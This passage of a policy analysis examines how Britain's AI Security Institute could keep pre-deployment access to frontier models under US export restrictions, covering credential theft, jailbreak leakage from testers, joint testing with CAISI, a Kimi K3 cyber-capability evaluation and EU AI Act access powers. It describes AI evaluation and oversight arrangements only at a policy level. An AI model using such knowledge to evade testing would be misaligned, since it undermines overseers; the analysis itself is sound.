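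Expiring credentials matter because stolen or forgotten accounts add to the risk at every level of access. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot company, Salesloft, and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data. An evaluator with accounts at several AI developers would be a similar target.

A sealed room is much less useful for stopping jailbreaks from leaking, because a tester's job is to find them, and she can remember a few sentences and write them down at home. The paper proposes an agreed procedure for reporting flaws, which relies more on trust and contracts than on physical security.

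Testing in a room the developer controls is also a problem for the evaluator. A government may have secret tests, for example on nuclear weapons, that it would not want a company to see or train its next model to pass. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model in its own building, but it would then need a copy of the weights, and providing one would clearly be an export.

None of these precautions would have satisfied the June order, because a British tester with the highest clearance, working in a locked room in San Francisco, would still have been a foreign person. Requiring clearance can also indirectly restrict testers by nationality. British vetting usually requires several years' residence in the UK, so AISI might have to exclude some of its foreign specialists from the tests.

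### Joint testing with CAISI

AISI and CAISI already work together. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both bodies helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and repair weaknesses, and that the companies gave AISI tools and safeguard details that were not public.

In July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The American models had their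 safeguards switched off for the comparison.

The two institutes can agree on methods and publish quickly, but they did so on Kimi K3, a foreign model that no American official wanted to keep from Britain. Nobody has shown that they would cooperate in the same way on a model Washington had restricted, and in September the White House asked developers to make AISI wait.

Joint testing could remove most of the delay that US-first access causes. If CAISI and AISI tested a model at the same time, the developer would wait 30 days instead of about two months. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI has agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, so the arrangement could also cover most of the leading American developers.

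British staff who used the model alongside CAISI's would lose access under another order like June's. In a sturdier arrangement, they would never use the model. AISI would send its tests to CAISI, whose staff would run them and return the transcripts. No new organisation would hold the model, and AISI could still choose the questions and check the answers. CAISI might have to remove working attack code from the transcripts, since the Commerce Department could argue that the code was controlled technology. The transcripts would also need protection because of how the matrix rates the exposure of test results. The plan would still depend on the goodwill of the department that issued the June order.

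Allies can also share test results with each other. Britain and Canada agreed in October to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This lets Canada benefit from Britain's access to restricted models, but it doesn't provide access to any model that Britain can't already test.

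### Can allies require access by law?

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model to judge compliance when those documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can ask for access through the provider's online interface or for deeper access, including to source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American executive order.

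The Act's powers cover only models that a provider puts on the EU market, and a model that Washington has restricted may never get there. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the AI Office had a weak basis for demanding access to it. The Act is more useful when the Americans cut off a model that Europeans are already using, though the evaluation then comes after release.

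Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need legislation to give AISI a similar power. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that the government has made no commitment. The article adds that any such law would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's July tests suggest that a law covering only the model would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

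Suppose Parliament required developers to give AISI each new model 20 business days before its British release, and the Commerce Department then banned the export of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not obey both. A British court could fine its British business or keep the product off the market, but it could not grant an American export licence or send officers to a data centre in Virginia. Anthropic's managers live mostly in the United States, where a wilful breach of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. They would almost certainly obey the export ban and accept the British penalty. Moving the model to a server in London would not help them, because American export controls still apply to an item once it is abroad.

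In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran. Many large ones, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. Since EU law could not stop these companies from complying with American restrictions, British law is unlikely to stop an American company from doing so.

A legal duty would work much better against a request like the one in September. The White House had no statutory basis for that request, so a developer with a legal duty to AISI could have replied that it had to follow British law. A developer might also respond to such a duty by delaying its British launch, in which case British customers would wait longer in exchange for stronger testing.

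Britain could pass such a law on its own. To keep testing while a binding order is in force, it would also need an American exemption that lets developers comply with the law. Only Congress can write an exemption that a commerce secretary cannot withdraw by letter.
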